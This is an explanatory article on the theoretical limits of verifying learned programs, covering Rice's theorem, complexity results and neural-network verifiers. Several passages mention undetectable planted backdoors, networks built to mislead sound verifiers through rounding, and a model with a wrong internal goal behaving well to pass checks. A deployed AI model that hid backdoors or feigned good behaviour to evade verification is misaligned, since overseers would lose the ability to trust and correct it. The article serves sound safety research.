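# Theoretical limits on verifying the properties and goals of learned programs

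## What does it mean to verify a property of a learned program?

To verify a program is to establish that it has a stated property, for example that a sorting routine returns every list in order, or that a railway signalling program never shows green on two crossing lines. Engineers have long done this for programs that people wrote. A trained neural network is also a program, but nobody wrote it line by line. Its developers choose an architecture, which fixes what arithmetic the network does and in what order. A training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well on a large body of examples. A learned program is a function from inputs to outputs, specified by its architecture and weights. Computability theory, complexity theory, cryptography and philosophy all bear on whether anyone can check such a program for a property, especially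 for what it aims at.

### A program made of weights

The arithmetic in a network is simple. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. In a ReLU network, the kind that most verification research assumes, the unit then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit might have three inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights +1, −1 and +1 and a bias of −1. For the input 101, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1. For the other seven inputs, it is zero or less, so the unit outputs 1 for 101 and 0 for everything else.

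The same construction works with 40 inputs. For any string of 40 bits, a unit responds to that string alone if its weights are +1 where the string has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and its bias is one minus the number of 1s. If the network outputs 1 minus the unit's output, and 1 means good behaviour and 0 means bad, then the network behaves well on all but one of its 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible inputs. Setting the weights and bias to zero gives a second network, which outputs 1 on every input. A perfect check would accept the second network and reject the first.

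### What a verifier has to do

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) states the general problem as deciding whether a trained network has a given property. The property usually takes the form given in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025): whenever the input lies in one region, the output lies in another. For the 40-bit network, the input region is the set of all strings, and the output region contains only the number 1. For an image classifier, the input region might be every picture within a small distance of a particular photograph of a cat, and the output region the label "cat". Nobody has written down such regions for "honest" or "harmless", so verifying those properties is difficult even before the mathematical problems arise.

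A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and accepts or rejects it as having the property. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) requires a verifier to be sound, complete and tractable. It is sound if it accepts only programs that have the property, complete if it accepts all of them, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the program. Any two of these requirements are easy to meet without the third. A verifier that rejects every program is sound and tractable, one that accepts every program is complete and tractable, and one that runs the program on every possible input is sound and complete. At a million inputs a second, this last verifier would take about 13 days to check the 40-bit network, and about three million times the age of the universe to check a network with 100 input bits.

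Practical verifiers make smaller sacrifices. Interval bound propagation passes a range of values, rather than a single value, through each layer of the network. The range always contains the true outputs but is often too wide, so the method never accepts a network that lacks the property, though it sometimes fails to accept one that has it. Agarwal trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs, then tried the method on ten nested boxes inside the square. It certified the boxes covering up to 49% of the square and gave no verdict on those covering 64% or more. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may have failed somewhere in the larger boxes.

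Papers define soundness and completeness differently. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lets a solver answer "unknown" and counts that answer as a failure of completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound only if both its proofs and its counterexamples are correct. Under the definitions above, a missing verdict counts as a rejection, and a false counterexample is a failure of completeness, not soundness.

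Even a sound verifier proves properties of a mathematical model of the network, but the machine that runs the network rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this difference to build networks that behave differently when deployed than the full-precision model does, and that provably mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

### Same behaviour, different workings

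A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program outputs for each input, while a structural property depends on how it computes those outputs. For example, insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the two. Both programs return the same output for any list of numbers, so they must share the semantic property "returns the list in order". Only merge sort has the structural property "cuts the list in half". *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) gives the exact test for a semantic property, which it calls "extensional": whenever two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. Rice's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about checking programs, applies only to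 semantic properties.

Training produces unintended structural differences. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined small networks that had learned to add as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some turn each number into an angle and add the angles. Others average two points on a circle and recover the sum from the midpoint. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both kinds carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Both findings can be true, just as insertion sort and merge sort are different algorithms but both comparison sorts. A structural property therefore needs a stated level of description before anyone can check it. Semantic properties have a milder version of this problem, because they depend on what counts as the output. According to *Modular addition without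 black-boxes* (2024), the midpoint networks' scores for each candidate answer include a factor that the angle-adding networks' scores lack. The two kinds can therefore agree on every answer and still differ if the scores count as the output.

### Two readings of "this system has goal G"

A claim about a system's goal can be semantic or structural, and people often make it without saying which they mean.

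On the behavioural reading, a system has goal G to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising G" predicts what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this. Its example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction from the cheese-seeking hypothesis, allowing for some error, has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure tracks how far the outcome departs from chance, regardless of direction.

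The structural reading concerns a program's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through options for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does no such search. No list of a system's outputs can establish whether it searches in this way. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd et al., 2026) gives a looser definition that experimenters can test. It defines a goal as an internal state that forms before the action, allows different means in different surroundings, and persists during the action.

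They looked for such states in a language model that was writing code to a list of sub-tasks. They copied the outputs of 122 of its attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) from just before the model began a step, and inserted them while the model was continuing a half-written program in another programming language. When the copied outputs came from the indentation before the line of code, the model carried out the original step in the new language about 87% of the time. This is good evidence of a goal in the structural sense. But the prompt stated these goals, and the kind that worries people is a goal that no one wrote down, which may be much harder to find.

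Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either reading picks out anything objective. A mouse's behaviour in one maze is consistent with wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a probe of its internal states presupposes a list of goals to look for. The objection is fair, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, concede that the field has no established method for attributing goals. Somebody therefore has to fix a definition before there is anything to verify. The choice matters because a system with the wrong internal goal may behave well whenever doing so serves that goal. It could then pass a check for the behavioural property but lack the structural one.

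### Three questions that people run together

"Can anyone verify an AI system?" may mean any of three questions. Is there one procedure that decides, for every program in some class, whether it has a given property? Can someone prove that a particular program has the property? Can someone be confident that it does, with or without a proof?

The 40-bit case shows how much the answers can differ. A universal procedure exists for networks of that size, since trying every input always works. A proof about the honest twin takes one line, because its weights and bias are zero and so its output is 1. Testing gives more limited confidence. If a million random inputs produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3.3 million of the 1.1 trillion inputs are bad. But this is almost no evidence against a single bad input, which a million random tests would have about a one in 1.1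 million chance of hitting.

A property that no procedure can decide for every program may still be provable for a particular one. A well-publicised argument by Alfonseca and colleagues went wrong on this point. They argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will do something unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, pointed out that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement either, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable, and engineers have proved far larger programs correct, including an operating system. The reply's logic seems right, but it is less reassuring for learned programs, because engineers can write code in a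 way that makes a proof easier, while ordinary training does not push the weights in that direction.

### Cost and access

Most of the limits on verification concern how much work a check takes and what information the checker can access. The terms used to describe these limits come from complexity theory and cryptography.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time | The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length | Insertion sort needs at most about n² steps for n items |
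| P | Yes-or-no questions that some method answers in polynomial time | Do two numbers share a factor above 1? |
| NP | Questions where every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | Does any input make this network output 0? |
| coNP | Questions where every "no" has such a proof | Does this network output 1 on every input? |
| Worst case | The cost on the hardest input of a given size | Finding a factor of a product of two large primes |
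| Average case | The typical cost on random inputs | Finding a factor of a random large number, which is even half the time |
| Black-box access | The checker can run the program on chosen inputs and see nothing else | Typing prompts into a chatbot |
| White-box access | The checker has the full code or weights | Downloading an open-weight model |
| One-way function | Easy to compute and, on random inputs, infeasible to invert | Multiplying two large random primes (as far as anyone knows) |

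*Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrates NP with a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a very long search to assemble but only one look to check. Similarly, a bad input to a network may be hard to find, but checking it takes a single run. Papers that call network verification NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NP, are strictly speaking describing the search for a bad input. Verifying that no bad input exists is a coNP problem.

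Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and the question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered two new proofs of an algebraic analogue. Complexity theorists had seen that analogue as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. That same autumn, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, an OpenAI proof overturned the hypothesis that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, needs exponential time. We can therefore no longer assume that a problem needs exponential time because it is NP-complete. Little has changed in practice yet, because the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The existence of one-way functions is a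 further assumption. It would imply that P and NP differ, but nobody has shown the converse.

Access can matter as much as computing power. Agarwal argues that a tractable verifier can never be both sound and complete, because it tries only finitely many inputs and some bad program will match a good one on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a program outputs 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between them. But the threshold is the program's only weight, so a verifier with white-box access can read it. The argument therefore limits black-box testing but does not, without further support, limit inspection. A verifier with white-box access could also find the 40-bit network's bad input by reading the signs of its weights.

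Four kinds of obstacle limit verification. The first is undecidability. For programs able to carry out arbitrary computations, no procedure gives the right answer about every program, however long it runs. The second is computational complexity. A correct procedure exists, as it does for any network with finitely many possible inputs, but it may take too long to be useful. The third is cryptographic hiding. Whoever trains a network may be able to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on special inputs, that no efficient inspection of the weights can find. The fourth is that the evidence may not determine the goal, because systems with different goals can behave identically.

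## Does Rice's theorem make it impossible to verify an AI's goals?

Arguments that nobody can verify an AI system usually start from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem rules out a sound and complete verifier for any nontrivial semantic property of programs in general, however long the verifier runs. It does not apply to a single pass through a fixed network, but it can apply when other software runs the network in a loop, with unlimited memory or with tools.

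### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, from any program's code and an input, whether the program eventually stops on that input or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure gets every case right. If one did, someone could write a program G that reads any program's code and uses the procedure to predict whether that program halts when given its own code. G then loops forever if the prediction is "halts" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". Given its own code, G halts exactly when the procedure predicts that it will not, so the procedure is wrong about G.

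Rice's theorem extends this result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. A program's behaviour here includes the inputs on which it runs forever and outputs nothing. No procedure can correctly determine from the code of every program whether it has such a property.

Take the property "never outputs a harmful action", and suppose that a verifier V accepts every program that has it and rejects every other. V would then solve the halting problem:

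1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program P that ignores its own input, runs T on I while suppressing T's outputs, and outputs a harmful action if T stops.
3. Give the code of P to V. Nobody needs to run P.
4. If T halts on I, then P outputs the harmful action and V rejects it. If T runs forever, then P never outputs anything and V accepts it.

V's verdict reveals whether T halts on I. Since no procedure can do that for every T and I, V cannot exist.

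The general proof has the same form. A program that runs forever on every input either has the property or lacks it. If it has the property, choose a program B that lacks it, and let P run T on I and then behave like B. P then lacks the property if T halts on I and has it otherwise. If the program that runs forever lacks the property, choose a B that has it. The proof works only if some programs have the property and others lack it, because otherwise there may be no suitable B. The property must also be semantic, meaning that two programs that behave alike either both have it or both lack it.

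Proving that a program is unsafe is easier than proving that it is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who approves or refuses programs using evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If a program performs the forbidden action, the evidence is the number of steps it takes to do so, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. But no system of checkable evidence covers all the safe programs, because it would have to cover every P whose T runs forever.

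### From programs to AI systems

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper calls it containable if some control procedure stops it whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I and, if T halts, carries out an operation that harms humans. A method that always predicted harm correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

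To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, they assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input (the state of the world) can include any program and any data for it, and that its language contains an operation that harms humans in finite time. Their definition of containment also requires allowing harmless actions, so switching the machine off for good would not count. They conclude that in practice people must accept some positive error rate, however small. That is true, but a cautious control procedure could make all its errors by refusing harmless actions.

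*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about alignment. It assumes a computable "judge", a function that approves at least one output and rejects at least one for every input. The model under examination may be any program. If a verifier existed for all such models, someone could build a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code. The model would then give an unacceptable output if the verdict was "aligned" and only acceptable ones if it was "misaligned", so the verifier would be wrong either way. Nobody has such a judge for human values, but the result holds even with one. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), keeps the argument and proposes building only models that always halt as a remedy.

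In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general AI agents. They recommend letting agents with different aims counterbalance one another. Undecidability alone cannot establish that perfect alignment is unattainable. It limits what a general procedure can find out about programs, and a program may be perfectly safe even if no such procedure would recognise it as safe.

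### One program or every program

CSER correctly replied to Alfonseca and colleagues that the theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. For a single program, the question "is it safe?" has one answer, so either a procedure that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" gets it right.

CSER also disputed the premise that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, but has reasons for choosing which ones to do. Developers could likewise build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs, such as train-scheduling software, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not operate under such restrictions.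 They may be right, but this is an engineering claim and does not follow from the theorem.

Still, the existence of a right answer does not help anyone find it. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every feasible test.

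Any fixed, sound system of certificates also misses some safe programs. For each such system, Pérez-Acle constructs a program, about as long as the system's own checking code, that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound system cannot contain that certificate, so the program searches forever and is safe, but the system never certifies it. Anyone who knows that the system is sound can use this argument to prove the program safe. The result therefore does not show that any particular safe program lacks a proof.

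Verifying a single program can also involve infinitely many questions, one for each input. No procedure can determine for every input whether the fixed program HaltHarm will do harm. This matters for a monitor that has to approve each request before an AI acts on it. The monitor can remain sound by refusing any request it cannot clear, but it will then refuse some harmless ones.

If the one program is an unstructured set of weights, a proof that it has or lacks a given property may be very long. Such a proof still exists if the network has finitely many possible inputs, because a complete list of its outputs is one. CSER thinks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs also suggest this, since the hard cases were adversarial and not typical. We can't tell from either source how long the shortest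 proof about a trained network would be.

In an open-ended environment, whether an output harms anyone depends on what other people and machines do with it, so a proof of harmlessness also needs a model of them. If the environment includes a computer that will run any code the AI sends, the halting problem applies again. A proof can avoid this by covering only the outputs. For example, "never sends the command that opens this valve" can be proved or refuted without a model of the rest of the plant. But nobody can list every harmful output this way.

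### When the program is certain to halt

A feed-forward network does a fixed number of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, then stops. Melo and colleagues point out that alignment is therefore decidable for such a network, since someone can apply the judge to its output on each of its finitely many possible inputs. The proof of Rice's theorem fails here at its second step, where P has to run T for as long as T takes, because a network with a fixed number of layers can't run a computation of unlimited length. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation needed to check every input.

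Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is finite. For example, a program could take a whole number n, run another program T on a fixed input I for n steps, and output a harmful action if T has halted by then and a harmless one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it is safe only if T never halts on I. A general method for checking whether such programs are safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

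A language model generates text by running the same network repeatedly, with each pass adding a token (a word or part of a word) to the text that the network reads on the next pass. Each pass halts, but the sequence of passes might never end. With unlimited external memory, a suitable model could run T one step at a time, recording each step, and output something harmful if T stopped. Rice's theorem would then apply to such models as a class. Real systems avoid this by stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens.

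The problem also returns when an agent can use tools. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents in which a language model repeatedly asks a computer to run programs and reads the results. One of their agents makes at most two requests. It runs a tool on the user's input and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. Predicting whether it will run the dangerous program can therefore be as hard as the halting problem. Restricting the agent to a list of approved tools does not solve this if one of them is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data.

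In most real agents, tools time out, the context (the record the agent reads before each action) holds a fixed number of entries, and each entry has a maximum size. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is decidable with all three limits, provided that someone can decide which requested programs are dangerous. If any one limit is removed, safety becomes undecidable again. For example, if the context can grow forever, its length can serve as a counter. After k rounds, the agent simulates T for k steps and makes a dangerous request if T has halted.

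Even with the limits, checking may be impractical. If the context holds ten entries, each a digit from 0 to 9, then by Franco and Gershenson's formula, a verifier with black-box access needs to examine up to 10,000,000,009 contexts to be right about every such agent. The problem remains hard in the worst case with white-box access, because it is PSPACE-complete. This means that it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

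Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion about time limits. If every program must stop within a million steps, a checker can run each one until it stops. But a program can use those steps to run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly the whole time limit on some programs, so in the worst case it is not much faster than a trial run in a sealed environment.

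A self-modifying system that is safe now may not stay safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers rules by which a program rewrites itself. If a rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no procedure can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status after the rewrite".

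Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This does not follow, because it again applies a result about all programs taken together to each individual program. A program could print its version number and then replace itself with a copy that prints the next number. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but it would be easy to prove that it will always be harmless.

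### Finite hardware of any size

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the finiteness of real computers does not provide a way around the halting problem, and specifically disputes the remedy that Melo and colleagues propose. The argument uses a theorem that Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about sentences of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", and finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them. A computer can check whether a sentence is true in one particular finite structure by trying every combination of objects. But no procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures, or even list exactly the sentences that are.

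The proof represents a program's run as a structure whose objects are moments in time and cells of memory. For any program T and input I, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run, in which each moment follows from the previous one by T's rules and T eventually halts. This sentence is true in some finite structure if T halts, because the run then uses finitely many moments and cells, and in no finite structure if T runs forever. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when T never halts.

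Gumbau Mezquita treats the structures as possible hardware configurations. It is decidable whether a system is safe on one configuration, but not whether it is safe on all of them. The mathematics is correct, but it adds little to the halting problem, which already concerns finite computations of any size, since a program that halts uses only a finite amount of memory. Trakhtenbrot's theorem does show that the finiteness of each machine is not enough to give a general procedure for guarantees at every scale. It does not apply to a particular model running on hardware with a known amount of memory, and it does not rule out particular proofs that cover every size. For example, a short proof by induction shows that insertion sort works on lists of any length.

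Gumbau Mezquita answers that a self-modifying system might move to a new configuration, where the old guarantee no longer holds. This is a good reason to cap the resources such a system can use.

### If goals are structural

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, but argues that the properties relevant to alignment are semantic because safety concerns what a system does. This fits the behavioural reading, which defines goals by what a system does. On the structural reading, which defines them by a system's internal structure, two systems with the same behaviour can have different goals, so Rice's theorem does not apply to the question of which goal a system has.

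This does not make the question decidable. Some structural properties are easy to check, such as whether a program has at most 100 states, but others are undecidable for much the same reason as semantic ones. Melo and colleagues list "reaches a certain internal state" as a semantic property, but it is structural, since two programs with identical outputs can differ in whether they reach the state. It is still undecidable, because a program can run T on I and enter the state only if T halts. The same construction works for Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, because a program can run T on I and begin searching for ways to achieve an internal objective only if T halts.

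These obstacles disappear for a fixed network with finitely many possible inputs. Anyone with the weights could run the network on every input and record every internal value. Whether the network has a given goal is then decidable in principle, once someone has specified exactly which patterns of weights and internal values count as having that goal.

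## How hard is it to verify a finite network exactly?

A verifier can decide any semantic property of a fixed network with finitely many possible inputs by trying them all. This takes about 13 days for the 40-bit network, but a language model has far more possible inputs. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. It allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

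An exact verifier therefore needs a way to rule out many inputs at once. Such methods exist and often work well, but nobody has found one that is fast on every network, and there is good reason to doubt that anyone will.

### A logic problem inside a network

The reason comes from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. For example:

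(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄) and (not x₁ or not x₃ or not x₄)

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not x₂" is 1 − x₂, and the first clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃))

If all three parts of the clause are false, the inner sum is 0, the ReLU unit outputs 1 and the expression is 0. If at least one part is true, the sum is 1 or more, the unit outputs 0 and the expression is 1. Adding the expressions for the three clauses gives a network with four inputs, three ReLU units and one output, which counts the satisfied clauses. On the input 0100 the first clause fails, so the network outputs 2. On 1100 it outputs 3, so the formula has a solution.

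Finding an input on which this network outputs 3 is the same task as solving the formula. With four variables there are only 16 inputs to try, but the same translation quickly turns a formula with thousands of variables into a network of similar size. A fast general method for finding such inputs would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

Most networks accept any number as an input, not just 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, each clause sums to 1.5, and the network's output indicates that every clause holds, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues, who published the first NP-completeness proof for ReLU networks in 2017, added units that were meant to force each input to be 0 or 1. But Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that these units also allow every value in between. Sälzer and Lange's repair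 uses two ReLU units to compute the distance between the input and ½. For inputs from 0 to 1, this distance is ½ only at 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem belongs to NP, which requires a short, checkable proof for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues had not shown that a bad input, the obvious choice for such a proof, can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are active, meaning they have positive sums. Once the list is fixed, every unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs 0, so the network is linear. Linear programming can then find a bad input, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. A network with k ReLU units has at most 2ᵏ such lists, so the difficulty comes from the number of these units.

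Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if all the weights and biases come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, extends the result to networks whose units are all ReLUs. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an essay that uses a similar encoding, points out that the problem is also NP-hard for any class of larger models that can contain such a layer.

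### Proving that no bad input exists

If an output of 3 is harmful, the network above is safe exactly when its formula has no solution. Deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete, so verifying that there is none is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in coNP.

This limits the length of proofs as well as the time it takes to find them. A bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe. If every safe network also had a short proof of safety, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Some safe networks therefore probably have only extremely long proofs of safety, although someone who understands how a particular network works may find a short proof for it. Computational Complexity reported that an OpenAI proof refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, but this does not change the conclusion because the proof gave no polynomial-time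 method for 3-SAT.

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verification remains coNP-complete even if it tolerates a small error rate, such as one failure in a million. However, if the error rate means the share of random inputs on which the system fails, then three million random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Random testing cannot give the same confidence about inputs an attacker chooses or situations the tests did not represent.

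### Transformers and circuits

Language models are transformers, networks built around attention heads. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied encoders, which process a whole text in one pass. They showed that, with exact arithmetic, it is undecidable whether any text, however long, makes a given encoder produce a stated output. Roughly, a long enough text can record the full run of any program that halts, and an encoder can check that each step follows from the one before. The encoder then accepts some text exactly when the program halts.

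With fixed-precision numbers, as on real hardware, the question becomes decidable, but in some cases it is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose "yes" answers have proofs of exponential length. Such a problem provably has no polynomial-time solution, whereas the difficulty of 3-SAT is only conjectured. But this hardness result depends on allowing very long texts. If the text must fit into a window of moderate size, one run of the model is enough to check any proposed text, so the search is again in NP.

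Exact questions about a network's workings can be just as hard. Interpretability researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this search are intractable even for plain layered networks, including searches for the smallest circuit. Many remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking a proposed circuit is a verification problem like the ones above. Some less ambitious questions about circuits can be solved quickly.

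### How practical verifiers work

Practical verifiers avoid listing inputs by computing bounds on the outputs for a whole region of inputs at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of how these bounds can vary in tightness. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum. Interval bound propagation gives a range of −2 to 2 for each unit, and therefore −4 to 4 for the output. But x₂ cancels out, so the output is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. The CROWN method gives this exact range because it expresses its bounds as linear formulas in the original inputs.

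ReLU units make this harder. A ReLU unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and outputs 0 for a negative one, so it behaves linearly if the sign of its sum is certain. But if the sum could lie anywhere between −1 and 3, CROWN has to enclose the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines. The upper line runs from an output of 0 at −1 to an output of 3 at 3, so at a sum of 0 it allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. Such errors build up across layers and may leave the bounds too loose to prove anything.

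Branch and bound removes the errors by splitting the problem. The verifier picks a unit whose sum could be positive or negative and considers each case separately. In each case the unit is exactly linear, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier drops any case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. With enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. These cases are the same lists of active units that Sälzer and Lange use in their proof, so a network with 300 units could require up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. In practice, the bounds often determine the signs of most units' sums and let the verifier drop most cases early.

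### What verifiers can handle

Verification researchers compare their tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

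The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Property | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions obeys stated rules | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Similar sentences get the same label | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
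| VGG16 | Changes to some or all pixels do not change the label | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verification tools have improved greatly on the older problems. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each, a single property could take days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each.

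The number of possible inputs is a poor guide to how hard verification is. An image for VGG16 consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number could stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there would be about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ possible images, far more than the number of possible 1,000-token prompts. A proof by bounds covers all these images without checking each one.

NP-hardness is also a poor guide to how hard a particular case is. One benchmark consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, encoded as ReLU networks. Trying every input for the largest would take millions of times the age of the universe, yet four tools solved all 100 within a limit of about 100 seconds each. Random formulas of this size are easy for modern logic solvers, so this result is not evidence that the worst case is any easier.

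How hard a network is to verify depends a lot on how it computes its function. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that it has more uncertain units but behaves exactly as before. Some developers train networks to be easy to verify, but checking them can still take too long. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties tested on six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

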